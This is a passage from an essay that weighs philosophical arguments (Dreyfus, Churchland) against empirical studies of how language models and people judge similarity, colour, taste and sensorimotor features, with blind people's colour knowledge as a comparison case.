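It isn't surprising that GPT-3.5 ignored colour, because short descriptions of objects often don't mention it. Gemini received the photographs, so it presumably had information about the colours but gave them little weight. A system can therefore receive a visual feature without treating it as important, which is roughly what Dreyfus would have expected. Both models are old, however. *Human and machine perception of material similarities* reports that a later model, GPT-4o, made the same choice as people 47% of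 the time when comparing materials, against 33% for guessing. People are not fully consistent either, so even a perfect predictor would match only about 67% of individual human choices on the everyday objects.

In *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025), Xu, Zhang and colleagues studied Llama 3 70B, a model that had learned only from text. They gave it a list of descriptions, each followed by the word it described, and then a new description. For "Earth's natural satellite", for example, the right word would be "moon". When the list had 24 descriptions, the model produced the right word 89% of the time. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity just before it produced each word, and counted two concepts as similar if the activity for them was similar.

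These similarities predicted 52.4% of people's odd-one-out choices, and the predictions were least accurate where people had chosen by colour or texture. But the researchers could also recover information about particular features from the same activity, for example that a cheetah is very fast for an animal but only of medium size. Across 52 combinations of a category and a feature, such as animals and speed, the median correlation between the recovered values and people's ratings was 0.82. So the model had learned much of what people know about these features, even if it did not weight them as people do when judging similarity. The researchers acknowledge that a model need not rely on this activity when it writes ordinary text.

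### Churchland's learned spaces

The philosopher Paul Churchland argued from the 1980s onward that training a network creates a space with many dimensions, in which similar cases lie close together, and that a concept is a region of that space. For instance, a network that learns to classify faces as male or female places typical faces of each sort in separate regions and ambiguous ones near the border. Matthew Brown, a philosopher whose dissertation Churchland supervised, explains the view in *Why We Should Be Reading Paul Churchland Right Now* on the Blog of the APA.

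This offers an answer to Goodman. Nobody has to specify beforehand the respects in which things count as similar, because the network learns to make the distinctions its task requires and to ignore many other differences. The account also suggests how two systems could share concepts even though their units work differently: their regions would have the same arrangement, with strawberries closer to cherries than to tanks in both.

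But an arrangement of regions might not determine what the regions are about. If every colour in a perfectly regular colour circle were replaced by its opposite, all the distances would stay the same, but red and green would have swapped places. A system that knew only the distances couldn't tell the two circles apart. In practice, other connections help, because people associate red with heat and blood, and green with grass. The more of these connections a system has learned, the fewer ways there are to rearrange its space without breaking any of them. Brown thinks language models have maps of this sort, and that they have some secondhand knowledge of the world because human writing contains it.

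*Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) tested how far the spaces of image-recognition networks differ from ours. Networks trained with text, or on a larger and more varied set of pictures, matched people's judgements considerably better than others did. The match also improved when researchers used some of people's odd-one-out choices to learn a linear transformation of a network's space, which can stretch some directions and shrink others. The improvement carried over to new pictures and to two other sets of human judgements. The networks must already have contained much of the relevant information, and the transformation learned from human choices weighted it better.

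This counts against the claim that only a learner with a body can have weights like ours. It counts less clearly against Dreyfus's explanation of where the weights come from, since the people who made the choices all had bodies.

### Taste, touch and movement

If bodily experience matters, its absence should show most clearly in what models know about the senses and movement. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts*, compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words. Some ratings were for features such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Others were for how much people experience a thing through each of six senses, including sensations inside the body, or by moving a particular part of the body. GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text, while GPT-4 and Gemini were also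 trained on pictures.

People disagree about such ratings, so the researchers tested whether a model agreed with an individual person less than another person did. They found no evidence of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on features unrelated to the senses or movement, but in only 4 of 24 for the senses and 2 of 20 for movement. All six of these results for the senses and movement came from GPT-4.

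Pictures seem to have helped. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, ratings improved most for the features most closely connected with vision, and this connection accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% from PaLM to Gemini. An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), reports that the correlation with people's ratings of visual experience was 0.27 for GPT-3.5 and 0.76 for GPT-4. But the companies have published little about how else the models differ. GPT-4's taste ratings were also much closer to people's than GPT-3.5's were, and taste has almost no connection with vision in people's ratings, so pictures can't be the whole explanation.

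GPT-4's success with taste is awkward for Dreyfus, because GPT-4 has never tasted anything. He could answer that the ratings measure what a model knows about people's experience, not whether taste matters to the model as it does to people.

Two other studies suggest that this distinction matters for models too. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) replicated experiments in which people list the properties of abstract concepts, typically including many sensory, social and emotional ones. All 21 models differed considerably from people in this task, although earlier work had found that models can approximate people's ratings when asked about the senses directly. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) estimated similarities from several tasks, including listing features and choosing the odd one out. People's similarities stayed much the same from task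 to task, but GPT-3's did not. The odd-one-out task alone would not have revealed this inconsistency, because GPT-3's choices accounted for 80% of the variation in similarities estimated from people's choices. GPT-3 is several generations out of date, but the same check is worth making on newer models.

### What people blind from birth know about colour

People blind from birth learn about colour mostly from what other people say and write. According to *Consensus Paper*, many can say that red is closer to orange than to green, and know that colours form a circle. Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, report that many also associate colours with adjectives much as sighted people do, such as red with hot and blue with cold.

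People born blind can also work out things about colour that nobody has told them. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, 19 adults blind from birth and 59 sighted adults estimated how many colours various objects were likely to have. Both groups estimated more colours for things such as fairytale books and fruit candies, where bright colours serve a purpose, than for instruction manuals and painkillers. A text-only version of GPT-4 gave similar but not identical estimates.

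This knowledge has limits. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour when asked to group them. In another study, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

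The blind participants in the sorting study knew which colour each fruit was, but gave colour little weight in deciding which fruits were alike. The exemplar model also separates a feature's value from its weight. These participants still have the concept of a lemon, and their judgements about lemons will agree with a sighted person's in nearly every case. Different weights produce different answers only when the features conflict, as in the photograph of a tank in sunshine. Sharing a concept therefore doesn't require identical weights, and a model's neglect of colour doesn't by itself show that it lacks our concepts of everyday objects.

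Dreyfus could point out, as he did about Madeleine, that blind people still have bodies. Their case shows that language can replace much of what one sense would have taught, but not that it could replace all the senses at once. A text-only model has no body or senses, and its ratings of the senses and movement suggest that language replaces bodily experience less completely as more of that experience is missing.

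### Borrowed similarity

Perhaps the models agree with us about similarity only because they learned our sense of it from texts people wrote, photographs people took and labels people chose. *Language writ large* suggests that some of the apparent depth in a language model's answers may come from constraints built into human language. For example, in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, GPT-4 divided the same colours into different categories depending on whether the question was in English or Russian. It received identical colour codes both times, so the difference must have come from the language.

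If so, Dreyfus was right about where the weights come from, but a network would not need a body of its own to acquire them. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how deeply sensory experience is embedded in language. If it is embedded very deeply, learning from language and learning from the senses are less different than they seem.

A learner can acquire a sense of similarity from others and still make it its own. Johnny, the boy at the zoo, learned which birds are alike partly from his father, but that sense became his own when he could sort the next swan without asking. Learning from others can't be what disqualifies the models, because it would also disqualify Johnny and anyone who has learned about colour by listening. A better test is whether the learner can judge similarity in cases where the people it learned from left no judgments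 to copy.

Invented words provide such a case. *Neuroscience News' Can AI Truly Grasp Colorful Metaphors Without Seeing Color?* describes a study in which colour-blind and colour-seeing adults agreed closely about which colours went with new words and abstract concepts. GPT was also consistent from one occasion to the next, but its associations differed considerably from people's. Stanford University (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 overwhelmingly linked the made-up word "gricker" with green. No colour is correct for "gricker", so this was not a mistake, but it does suggest that the model had acquired its own settled sense of similarity, which it applied beyond its examples and which differed from ours.

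Dreyfus's argument is strongest where people's interests change. A model can compare bags by weight if someone says that weight is what matters, but a passenger who has to carry her bag up four flights of stairs doesn't need to be told. If a common fruit became poisonous, people who ate it would start to group it with dangerous things, and a text-only model would have to learn this from them. Most people would also learn it from them, without having eaten the fruit, and would still understand the warning. But a community of people could discover the danger for itself because some of its members would get sick, which could not happen in a community of text-only models.
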